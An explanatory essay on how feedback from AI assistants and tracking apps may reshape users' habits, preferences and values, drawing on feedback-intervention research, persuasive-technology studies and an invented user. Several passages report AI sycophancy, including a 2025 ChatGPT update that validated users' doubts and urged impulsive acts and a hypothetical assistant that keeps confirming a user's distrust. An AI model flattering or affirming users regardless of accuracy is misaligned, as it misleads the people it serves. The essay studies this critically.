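# How AI feedback changes the values and habits of its users

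## Performance, habits and values: what feedback can change

Feedback is information about how well a person is doing something. Psychologists use the term *feedback intervention* when an outside agent deliberately gives a person feedback on a task, as a teacher does with a mark or a coach with a correction. Most research examines whether feedback improves performance. It often does, though *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), which pooled 607 measured effects, found that more than a third of interventions made performance worse.

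AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now give feedback too. They run on large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of text to produce new text. People consult them about far more than schoolwork. In a random sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6% came from people who wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About three-quarters of those conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Feedback on these matters could improve people's decisions, but it could also change what they want, what they value and what they do without thinking.

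### What may change in one user

Ruth, an invented user, runs a small charity and opens the same assistant most days. In the morning she pastes in drafts of funding applications and asks for comments. After lunch she enters the length of her run and gets a remark on her progress. For the past two weeks she has also been asking whether she was in the wrong in a quarrel with an old friend, who stopped answering messages after Ruth missed her birthday.

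Six months later, Ruth's applications are better. This may be only a change in output, since without the assistant her drafts might be as loose as before. She may also have picked up a *habit*, meaning behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. When she finishes a paragraph, she copies it into the chat window before rereading it herself.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Ruth may now prefer to take the quarrel to the assistant, when she once would have rung her sister. *Reliance* means turning to an assistant for something one would otherwise do alone or with other people, so Ruth's reliance has grown if she acts on that preference. A *value* is a standard that a person uses to judge what matters, and is more general and stable than a preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly define values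 as guiding principles that hold across situations, and exclude shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. If Ruth came to judge all her friendships by how little they ask of her, one of her values would have changed.

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way across situations. Someone who has become slower to apologise to friends, colleagues and strangers has a changed disposition. *Character* is all of a person's values and dispositions, including traits such as patience and honesty.

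A change at one of these levels does not always bring a change at another. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. Their behaviour has changed and they have lost a skill, but they can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Motivation can also change while behaviour stays the same. Last year Ruth ran five kilometres because she liked the river path, and she may now run the same distance to get a comment from the assistant. If so, her *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake and not for a score, reward or approval, has weakened even though her times are the same.

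One way values themselves may shift is *value capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for a simple external measure replacing a person's richer values. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add to the step counts on their fitness trackers. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and awkward can use a step count without being captured by it, if they aim at steps for a few months, then ask whether their body feels better and drop the target if it doesn't. For Nguyen, capture begins when the measure, exactly as the device supplies it, dominates the person's reasoning about exercise.

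### How an assistant differs from a teacher

Ruth's English teacher commented on her essays perhaps three times a term, while the assistant comments on her prose, her running and her friend several times a day, at any hour. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a general-purpose assistant can connect advice on topics that people used to take to separate services or relationships. It can also tailor an explanation to the user's latest objection. Because the exchange is mostly private, the assistant has only Ruth's account of the birthday, whereas a sister who heard it might remember other birthdays.

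Ruth's reactions also change the feedback she gets, in several ways. Within a conversation, each reply depends on what she has already typed, so if she objects to "you may owe her an apology", the next reply may be softer. If the product has a memory feature, a stored note that Ruth dislikes blunt comments can affect next week's replies. The developer may also use ratings from many users to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and everyone then gets the changed model. Li and colleagues warn against confusing these processes. An assistant can adapt closely to one user without any change to its parameters.

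Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation of the disagreement. Over many sessions, the replies keep confirming the same interpretation, and the person finds it harder to consider others. Li and colleagues add that change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm. People ask for advice because they want something to change, and a useful assistant may leave them more confident or less lonely.

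The older term *persuasive technology* covers some of these effects. It refers to technology designed to change attitudes or behaviour without force or deception. A running app that praises a streak clearly qualifies. An AI's comments on a user's quarrel with a friend are harder to classify, because they can change how the user sees the friend even though the developer may not have intended it.

### Training on ratings, and sycophancy

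Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it towards replies that people judge to be good. To do this, they commonly show human raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. If the message were Ruth's question about the birthday, one reply might suggest an apology and the other might assure her that a real friend would have understood.

The developers use many such choices to train a second program, a *reward model*, which scores any reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If one reply scores g points higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−g). That chance is 50% when g is 0, 73% when g is 1, and 88% when g is 2. The assistant then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant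 so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now mix in other material, such as examples they generate from written rules of conduct, but Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback still plays a central part.

An *approval signal* is any rating, choice or continued use that developers treat as evidence of a good response. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions, so these signals tend to arrive before users know how things turn out. For example, Ruth can give a comforting reply a thumbs-up long before she learns whether her friend will call back.

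*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views or conduct whether or not this is warranted. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires that the user signal a belief, preference or self-image and that the reply move towards it at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or a needed correction, so kindness alone does not count. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) develops a distinction between agreement and praise. A reply might call a user's draft superb and still dispute its central claim, or accept the claim without praising the draft.

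In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. It began to withdraw the update within three days. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes in combination and says that user ratings probably amplified it. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can amplify a bias towards agreement already present in the ratings.

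The strength of that lean is less clear than the story suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. In the collection with the strongest lean, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In another, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the lean appeared in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper found a larger effect from personal information. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement across 14 models by about 7 percentage points. A *percentage point* is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 27% is 7 percentage points.

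### Four tests for a changed disposition

Ruth's own history cannot settle what the assistant did to her. She might have mellowed anyway, or the friend might have. Evidence that feedback changed a disposition, and did more than raise performance, is strong when the change passes four tests:

- It persists after the feedback stops.
- It appears in new situations, which the feedback never covered.
- It shows in what people choose or enjoy when nobody is scoring them.
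- It exceeds the change in a comparison group that went without the feedback.

The last of these also gives a way to identify an *induced preference shift*, a change in a user's preferences caused by the system serving them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures such a shift against a baseline, an estimate of how the person's preferences would have developed under some reference course, such as minimal intervention. Researchers estimate the baseline from a group because nobody can observe how a single person's preferences would have developed under that other course.

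Suppose 400 adults take part in a trial of an assistant that comments on difficult messages to friends and relatives. The researchers want to know whether the comments make people more willing to put things right with them or only improve the messages. Chance alone decides who gets the assistant and who writes without comments (*random assignment*), so people who were about to change for other reasons fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers. The researchers remove the assistant after eight weeks and test everybody again four weeks later.

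Independent judges score the messages from 0 to 10, and both groups begin with an average of 5.0. At week 12, each participant faces a staged appointment mix-up that is partly their fault, and the researchers note who apologises. Finally, participants may spend ten paid minutes either ringing someone they have fallen out with or doing a word puzzle.

| Invented result | Assistant group | Comparison group | Difference |
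| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message quality at week 8, assistant still in use | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 points |
| Message quality at week 12, no assistant | 5.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 points |
| Apologised in the staged mix-up | 46% | 34% | 12 percentage points |
| Chose to ring the other person | 31% | 30% | 1 percentage point |

To compare results on different scales, researchers often report the *effect size d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation here is 1.5, d is 1.7/1.5, or about 1.1, for the gap at week 8 and about 0.3 for the gap at week 12.

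So most of the improvement was in performance with help and disappeared when the help ended, though some of it lasted. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the lasting gain at 0.9 points, but the comparison group gained 0.4 without any comments, perhaps from practice. The staged mix-up suggests that the lasting improvement also carried over to a new situation. Yet participants were no keener than anyone else to mend a quarrel when they had a free choice. They seem to have learned how to apologise, which is a skill and perhaps a habit, but the trial gives little reason to think that reconciliation had come to matter more to them. This conclusion rests largely on the choice test, because skills can also persist and carry over to new situations.

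Studies seldom run all four tests. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Before the second dilemma, they randomly assigned participants either to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything. Afterwards, the participants who had chatted gave more weight to personal aims, especially achievement and status, relative to duties towards others. Their shift exceeded that of the readers, whose scores also rose slightly, by d = 0.37 to 0.51. By the next dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

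The effect therefore passed the comparison test but did not last. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during one judgement. Their result concerns those priorities. The chats also took a few minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the shift. Still, a temporary effect can matter to someone like Ruth, who will have another such conversation tomorrow and may make a decision while it lasts.

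*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial on preferences, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Among participants assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. The difference between the two changes is 12.8 percentage points, which is substantial for a month of short chats. However, the groups' preferences already differed considerably before the first conversation, even though the researchers had assigned topics at random. This could be due to chance, or to the dropouts and exclusions that reduced the sample from 2,539. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences. They last surveyed participants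 at the end of the 28 days and asked only what they would choose, so nobody knows how many later used AI when they might have called a friend.

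## How feedback shifts attention from the task to the self

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that telling people how they are doing improves their performance. In 1913 Edward Thorndike supplied a theory for this, the *law of effect*, under which positive feedback should help by rewarding correct behaviour and negative feedback should help by punishing mistakes. In 1956 R. B. Ammons reviewed fifty years of experiments and concluded that feedback increases learning and motivation.

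In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi describe findings that Ammons left out. The psychologist S. L. Pressey had tested a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Most students learned more with it, but those studying Russian vocabulary learned less. Ammons mentioned only the successes. He also took the fact that people like to receive feedback as evidence that it improves their work, but a writer could ask for comments often without writing any better. The approval signals that AI developers collect have the same problem, because users can approve of feedback that doesn't improve their work.

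### What 607 comparisons found

Two years before that article, Kluger and DeNisi had reviewed the original experiments for *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. They searched about 2,500 papers and 500 technical reports. To be included, a study had to measure performance and compare people who received feedback with people who did not. It also needed at least ten participants and enough data to calculate an effect, and it could not combine the feedback with another treatment. The 131 reports that met these conditions yielded 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations of roughly 12,000 people.

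Pooling results in this way is called *meta-analysis*. The mean effect was d = 0.41, which would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 66% of it. That is a useful gain, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

Chance alone produces some negative results, especially in small experiments. After Kluger and DeNisi trimmed the most extreme effects, the mean effect was 0.38 and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 0.45. Sampling error, the random variation from testing a limited number of people, accounted for only 0.09 of that 0.45. If feedback had the same true effect of 0.38 everywhere, the results would have a standard deviation of √0.09, or 0.3, and only about 10% would fall below zero.

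The remaining variance, 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36, reflects real differences between interventions. Its square root is 0.6, so zero lies 0.38/0.6, or about 0.63, standard deviations below the mean. If the effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 26% of them are below zero, which means roughly one feedback intervention in four makes its recipients perform worse on average. Individuals also vary within each study, so an intervention that helps most people may still harm some.

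Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that information about failure and information about success differ in their average effect, so their results do not support blaming criticism in particular when feedback backfires. The finding also counted against the law of effect, which did not explain why either kind of information should backfire so often.

### Where attention goes

Kluger and DeNisi proposed an explanation called *feedback intervention theory*, which assumes that people regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that her funding application leaves out the cost of helping one person. She compares the comment with her idea of a good application and notices a gap, which gives her a reason to act.

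But Ruth has more than one gap to worry about. The application lacks a figure, it is further from finished than she had hoped, and she may be a less capable director than she would like. Her attention is limited, and only the gaps she attends to affect what she does next. Feedback matters because it changes which gap she thinks about.

The theory arranges these objects of attention in three levels:

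- **Task learning** concerns the details of how to do the task, such as where the missing figure should go.
- **Task motivation** concerns how well the task as a whole is going and how much effort to put in. People's attention normally sits around this level.
- **Meta-task processes** concern what the task means for the person's other goals, including their view of themselves.

"Add the cost per person to the second paragraph" keeps Ruth's attention on the details of the task. "This is weak for someone with your experience" and "You are a gifted writer" both invite her to think about her competence. The central prediction is that feedback helps less as it moves attention up the levels, away from the task and towards the self.

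Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons for this. Thinking about oneself uses mental resources that the task needs and can stir emotions that interfere with the work. The person may also put some effort into a different goal, such as protecting their good opinion of themselves. Ruth might spend ten minutes explaining to the assistant why the omission was reasonable, without adding the missing figure to the application.

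According to the 1996 paper, people can deal with a gap by trying harder, but they can also lower the standard, reject the feedback or give up on the goal. If Ruth decides that small charities need not account for their costs so precisely, she closes the gap without changing the draft. One such decision about one form would hardly amount to a new value, but if she made it repeatedly, about many kinds of work, she might come to care less about accuracy. Kluger and DeNisi's data do not cover anyone for long enough to show whether this happens.

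The theory also helps explain why good and bad news have similar average effects. In Kluger's studies, the further people's results exceeded their standard, the better they felt and the more their thoughts strayed from the task. Separately, a large gap in either direction made people more aroused (alert or agitated) and led them to think more about the task. So excellent marks can please a student, distract them and engage them in the work at once. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that such reactions may help on some tasks and hurt on others, and that pleasant feelings may aid creativity while arousal may impair performance.

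### Simple tasks, hard tasks and goals

Attention to the self is not always harmful. An audience tends to improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on difficult ones, and Kluger and DeNisi expect feedback that draws attention to the self to work similarly. Their data partly fit this, since feedback had better effects on simple or familiar tasks than on complex or unfamiliar ones. People doing complex or unfamiliar tasks may therefore gain the least from feedback, even though they need it most.

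In a 1996 experiment by B. Kairi, participants saw three lights and had to reach for the one furthest from the other two. Some worked alone, and others had an experimenter sitting beside them. Those with company moved their hands faster but took slightly longer to start moving, which is when they were deciding where to reach. The delay was small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, company had opposite effects on two parts of the same task, and a score that combined both times could show no effect.

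Such feedback may affect Ruth's running and her messages differently. Running a familiar route takes little thought, so a comment that makes her want to look like a serious runner may speed her up. A message to a hurt friend is harder to get right, and if the assistant tells her how emotionally mature she is, she may think about her maturity instead of her friend. Nobody in these studies wrote to a friend, so this is a prediction from the theory.

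Clear goals seem to reduce the risk. Feedback has stronger effects when it accompanies goal-setting, probably because the person compares it with the goal and keeps their attention on the work. Kluger and DeNisi also found that employees who wanted more feedback than they received often lacked clear goals. People who frequently ask an assistant for its opinion might sometimes do so because they lack clear goals too, and more opinions would not then supply those goals.

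### Praise, threat and computers

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by comparing studies whose feedback had different features. The figures below are average effect sizes from their 1996 analysis. For threat to self-esteem, they compared high-threat and low-threat situations.

| Feature of the feedback | Average d with the feature | Average d without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
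| Content that discourages the recipient | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 (low threat) |
| Information on progress since earlier trials | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Delivery by computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Praise and discouragement were both associated with weak or harmful effects, despite their opposite tones. The law of effect cannot easily explain the result for praise, which should work as a reward. Feedback intervention theory can explain both results, because praise and discouragement are both likely to turn attention to the self. Praise also differs from information about success, such as "You found nine of the ten errors," because praise like "You're a natural proofreader" is about the person rather than the task.

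Feedback on progress since earlier trials was associated with the largest effect in the table. This feedback tells people how their work is changing, which should keep their attention on the task. Comparing them with other people would more easily make them wonder how good they are. Thorndike noticed that school grades can impede learning, and he blamed their vagueness and the comparison with classmates.

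Kluger and DeNisi caution that these features are correlated, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. Computers in older experiments typically reported only whether an answer was correct, while teachers were more likely to add praise or look disappointed. The advantage of computers might come from what they reported and have little to do with the machine. The table also compares separate studies, with different tasks and participants. To measure the effect of praise alone, a researcher would have to assign it at random and keep everything else the same.

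For the same reason, the figure for computers is weak evidence about present-day chatbots, many of which praise their users freely. Guo and Wang (2024) compared comments by ChatGPT and by teachers of English in China on the same students' argumentative essays. ChatGPT wrote considerably more, and its comments contained more instructions and more praise, whereas the teachers more often gave information or asked questions. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, describe these findings but also suggest that AI might keep learners' attention on the task by avoiding emotionally charged replies. A grammar checker probably does this, but an assistant loses much of that advantage if it opens with "What a thoughtful and beautifully written essay".

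### Later reviews of feedback in education

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 educational studies with more than 61,000 participants in total and, like Kluger and DeNisi, found large differences between studies. The average effect was d = 0.48. Hattie's earlier, widely cited work had put it between 0.70 and 0.79, but that work averaged the results of existing meta-analyses, which gave small reviews the same weight as large ones and sometimes counted a study twice.

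Feedback had larger effects on cognitive and motor skills than on motivation and behaviour. This is some evidence that feedback doesn't easily reshape people, because motivation and behaviour are closer to character than a test score is. However, we can't tell from an average gain in motivation whether people's reasons have changed, as Ruth's reason for running might.

The 2020 analysis is also only partly independent of the one from 1996, because Wisniewski and colleagues reused the educational studies in Kluger and DeNisi's data. They included studies that tested students before and after feedback without a comparison group, so part of the improvement in those studies may be ordinary learning.

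Their review usefully distinguishes feedback about the self from feedback about *self-regulation*, which is how people plan, monitor and correct their own work. If Ruth is asked "How could you check whether this argument convinces a reader who disagrees?", she has to examine her own thinking in order to improve the argument. Being told "You're so persuasive" gives her nothing to do. Feedback about the self, which is often praise, was the least effective kind in the earlier research that Wisniewski and colleagues summarise.

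### Feedback from AI

Software that marks essays and suggests corrections has existed for decades, and students who use it write better on average. *Automated feedback and writing* (Fleckenstein et al., 2023) combined 20 studies with 2,828 participants and found an effect of g = 0.55 (Hedges' g is nearly the same as d, but corrected for small samples). The estimate would have been 0.77 without accounting for how well the students wrote beforehand.

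Those results do not establish how AI feedback compares with feedback from a person, which Kaliisa and colleagues examined using 41 articles covering 4,813 students. In the 11 articles that compared performance after the feedback, students did slightly better with feedback from AI than from teachers or peers (g = 0.25). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with a small disadvantage for AI as well as a sizeable advantage. In another 14 articles, which measured improvement from a starting test, the average effect was 0.36, with a wider interval of −0.37 to 1.10.

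This does not prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, as Kaliisa and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between −0.87 and 1.37, a range that includes both serious harm and very large benefit. The evidence was also old by the standards of the technology. They searched for studies in January 2024, and only 5 of the 41 articles clearly used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Twenty used systems that follow fixed rules, and 33 concerned language and writing. We can therefore infer little from these studies about an assistant that discusses a student's essays as well as personal matters such as a break-up.

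*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 329 students on a design and programming course at an Australian university. Over a 12-week semester, the students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and a language model commented on their drafts. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of feedback. Directive comments gave explicit corrections, such as a better wording for a wrong answer. Metacognitive comments asked questions, such as whether all the wrong answers belonged to the same category. Hybrid comments did both.

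| Result | Directive | Metacognitive | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of the suggestions | 83 words | 97 words | 134 words |
| Drafts that students revised | 21.1% | 12.1% | 27.5% |
| Estimated time before submitting | 108 seconds | 87 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Estimated quality of the finished work, out of 5 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.75 |

Students in the metacognitive group, who received only questions, revised their drafts least often. The gap in revision between the hybrid and directive groups could be due to chance, as could all the differences in time, quality and students' confidence in their work. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that students in the metacognitive group may have thought carefully and decided to leave their drafts alone. The average time of 87 seconds is consistent with that, but also with students reading the questions and moving on.

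The trial shows that the form of a comment can change what people do next, even when the finished work is no better. However, it does not directly test Kluger and DeNisi's theory. Every student received the same kind of summary and the same kind of remarks on the draft's strengths, so the trial could not isolate the effect of praise, and no group went without feedback. The most interesting question about character is whether students who had spent a semester answering questions about their drafts began to ask such questions themselves. To find out, the researchers would have had to take the AI away and watch how the students worked.

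### AI tutors

AI tutors, which combine feedback with explanations and practice problems, have shown encouraging results in randomised trials published in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 secondary school students in Sierra Leone. Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations.

Another trial, *StudentBench* (2026), randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested assistants that instructors had set up for their own courses. Many of these coached students through a problem without giving away the answer. This may matter because a student who can get the answer by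 asking has less reason to work it out. The tutors in these trials did more than comment on students' work, so the trials do not show how much of the gain came from feedback.

### From performance to character

All of these trials measured learning or performance. Kaliisa and colleagues also looked for effects on what they call learning dispositions, which include motivation, engagement, attitude and confidence in one's ability. Twelve of the articles they reviewed reported such outcomes, but the measures varied too much to combine. Most of the differences between AI and human feedback could have been due to chance, and several of the others conflicted. Compared with human feedback, AI feedback improved students' attitude to learning by 0.66 in one study and worsened it by 0.71 in another.

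The comparison also depended on who gave the human feedback. In a study by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2023), students enjoyed AI feedback 0.55 more than peer feedback but only 0.06 more than teacher feedback. Enjoying a piece of feedback is not yet a disposition, since the enjoyment may be gone by the following week.

There is a little evidence on how long gains in learning last. Kaliisa and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Azevedo and Bernard (1995) of feedback in computer-based teaching. The average effect was 0.80 in 22 studies that tested students immediately and 0.35 in nine that tested them later. The two averages come from different studies, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that the effect at the end of a lesson is permanent.

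In feedback intervention theory, Kluger and DeNisi explain what happens to attention after a comment. Lasting change in character is an inference from the theory, and it assumes that repeated comments train a habit of attention that continues when no comment is coming. Ruth might begin by wondering what the assistant thinks of her draft. After several months of praise and criticism, she might start any new task, even one she does alone, by thinking about how it reflects on her. That would be a changed disposition, and if she came to choose her work for the compliments it brought, her values might have changed too.

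The theory allows other outcomes. Ruth might get so used to compliments that she skips over them, and they would soon stop drawing her attention to herself. Or she might learn from the assistant's more specific comments what a good application requires, and become less anxious about her ability because she can judge the work for herself. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by varying the comments over several months, applying the four tests for a changed disposition, and recording what people think about as they work. Jordan Etkin's experiments on personal tracking come closer to such a test, because they measured people's enjoyment as well as their output.

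## How trackers, scores and likes change habits and motives

Step counters, home energy reports and apps that remind people to take their medicine are examples of persuasive technology. Researchers tested such products long before chatbots became common. A few also checked whether people kept up the new behaviour after the feedback stopped, and whether they still wanted to do the activity.

### What reviews of persuasive technology counted

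In 2014, Juho Hamari and colleagues reviewed 95 studies of persuasive technology, almost half of which concerned health or exercise. Researchers reported positive results in 52 of the studies, partly positive results in 36 and no positive results in 7. Orji and Moffatt (2016) reviewed 85 papers on health and found full success more often, in 64 of them. Another 14 reported partial success and 7 reported none.

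Kluger and DeNisi, by contrast, found that more than a third of feedback effects were negative. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two reviews combined their results, though apps may also be more reliable than teachers and managers. Kluger and DeNisi averaged effects from studies with comparison groups, while the persuasive technology review sorted studies into successes and failures and included some without comparison groups.

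A count also gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of ten thousand. The median sample in Hamari and colleagues' review was 26 people. Chance can easily produce a large difference in a group that small, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking difference than a disappointing one.

Partial successes are especially hard to interpret. Suppose researchers test a useless app on ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve through luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the app could then count as a partial success. Even when a product works, feedback may not be the reason. About 80% of the studies in Orji and Moffatt's review combined several strategies, such as tracking, reminders, rewards and competition with friends.

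Few of these studies examined changes in a person's motives or habits. Only 8 of the 95 studies that Hamari and colleagues reviewed examined attitudes as an outcome. In Orji and Moffatt's review, 44% of the studies aimed to change behaviour, 17% motivation and about 5% habits. Some researchers who wanted to change behaviour measured attitudes or motivation instead, because a lasting change in behaviour takes a long time to establish.

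The studies in Orji and Moffatt's review lasted from 15 minutes to three years, and most researchers did not follow up their first test. Later reviews describe similar gaps. *A panoramic view of personalization based on individual differences* covers 72 studies of personalised persuasion, of which only 34 gave their duration and only eight ran for more than six weeks. *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* covers 92 studies of digital health, none of which assessed long-term effects. *Trends in Persuasive Technologies for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* (Aldenaini, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2020) classed 51% of 170 papers as fully successful, 29% as partly successful and only 2% as unsuccessful. So these products often change something while people use them, but we can't infer much from these counts about what happens later.

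### Whether habits outlast the prompts

A phone reminder can get Ruth to run every evening for a year without her forming a habit, and she may stop running when the reminders stop. If she has formed a habit, coming home from work and seeing her shoes by the door may be enough to get her to run.

People who monitor their own behaviour often relapse soon after they stop monitoring it, and many abandon their trackers. However, people usually decide for themselves when to give up a tracker. A runner might delete her app because she has already lost interest in running, in which case the loss of feedback would not explain why she runs less. To measure the feedback's effect, researchers have to choose at random who loses it.

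Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, analysed three trials of home energy reports involving 234,000 American households. The company Opower posted reports to some households every month or every quarter. Each report compared the household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses and gave advice on saving energy. The other households received no reports. After about two years, Opower stopped the reports for roughly 36,000 randomly chosen households and continued them for the other recipients.

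Households cut their electricity use within days of the first report, but those on quarterly reports lost about half of that saving within two months. They cut their use again after each of the next few reports, then slipped back. After the fourth report, these swings became much smaller and the overall saving kept growing. By the second year, households that received reports used about 3% less electricity than those that did not.

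When the reports stopped, the saving shrank by only 10–20% a year. Over the following two years or more, these households still used about 2% less electricity on average than the comparison group. If the saving kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would take five to ten years to disappear. But continuing the reports made the saving 50–60% larger.

Allcott and Rogers suggest that the first reports worked as cues. A report might remind someone to switch off the lights when leaving the house, but the person's motivation would fade after a week or two. After many reports, the person would have switched off the lights often enough to form a habit.

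Households might also have bought more efficient equipment, which would keep saving electricity even after they forgot the report. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports joined the utility's programmes for insulation, appliances and similar improvements, compared with 44 among those that did not. That difference explained only a small part of the saving. The rest must have come from habits and from smaller purchases that the utility did not record, such as light bulbs, but the data cannot separate the two.

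This is unusually good evidence that feedback can have lasting effects on behaviour, but it doesn't show why people continued to save. Some may have come to care about waste, while others may have liked the smaller bills or got used to turning off the lights without thinking about it. Allcott and Rogers measured electricity use, which would look the same in each case.

Their explanation also suggests that what people practise matters. The reports left households to switch off their own lights. If an assistant asks Ruth to find the weakest sentence in her draft, she practises looking for it. If the assistant rewrites the sentence for her, she mostly practises pasting text into a chat window, and she may keep that habit instead.

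### When measuring makes an activity less enjoyable

Feedback can make people do more of an activity while weakening their reasons for doing it. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin, a professor there. In the first, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring simple shapes. While they worked, Etkin told some of them how many shapes they had finished. Those students coloured more shapes than the others but enjoyed it less, and their colouring was less creative.

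Etkin then ran an experiment on walking with 95 students. She offered one group a pedometer for the day, and all but four accepted. She asked them to check their steps regularly. The comparison group wore pedometers with the display taped shut and believed they were testing how comfortable the device was. The students who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed walking less, even though they had chosen to wear the pedometer.

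The instruction to check might itself have made the walk less enjoyable, so in a third experiment, with 100 people, Etkin told some of those with a visible display to look only if they wanted to. Of these, 71% later said they had checked regularly. As before, participants who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

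The remaining experiments involved reading. Etkin asked 310 people to read for eight minutes and showed some of them how many pages they had read. She also described reading as fun to some participants, as useful and educational to others, and not at all to the rest. Seeing the page count made reading feel more like work and reduced enjoyment, except among participants who were told that reading was useful.

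This result suggests that tracking does the most harm to activities people do for pleasure. Ruth already regards funding applications as work, so a tally of finished sections might do little harm. A remark on her pace every afternoon could do more harm to her running, which she took up for pleasure.

Another 236 people read for eight minutes, some of them with page counts, and then all read for two more minutes without the counts. Those who had seen their page counts read less in the last two minutes. To test whether the counts were simply a distraction, Etkin asked some participants to remember an eight-digit number as they read. They read less but enjoyed reading just as much. She concluded that page counts distract readers from the story and also draw their attention to output.

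In the last experiment, 66 people read for eight minutes, and half of them could check their progress by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. Those who could check read more pages, but they were less likely to keep reading when Etkin then offered everyone the chance.

As Kluger and DeNisi's results would suggest, people in Etkin's experiments who could follow their progress did more. But a manager or app developer who looked only at output would count all six experiments as successes. Etkin's results pass two of the four tests for a changed disposition, because she used comparison groups and people with page counts read less when nobody was counting. However, she followed participants for only minutes after the counting stopped, or for the rest of the day in the walking experiments, so her results don't show whether the walkers enjoyed walking less a month later.

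### Older experiments with rewards

Etkin's explanation comes from earlier research on rewards. In her paper's abstract, quoted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, she argues that measurement can weaken intrinsic motivation even without external incentives.

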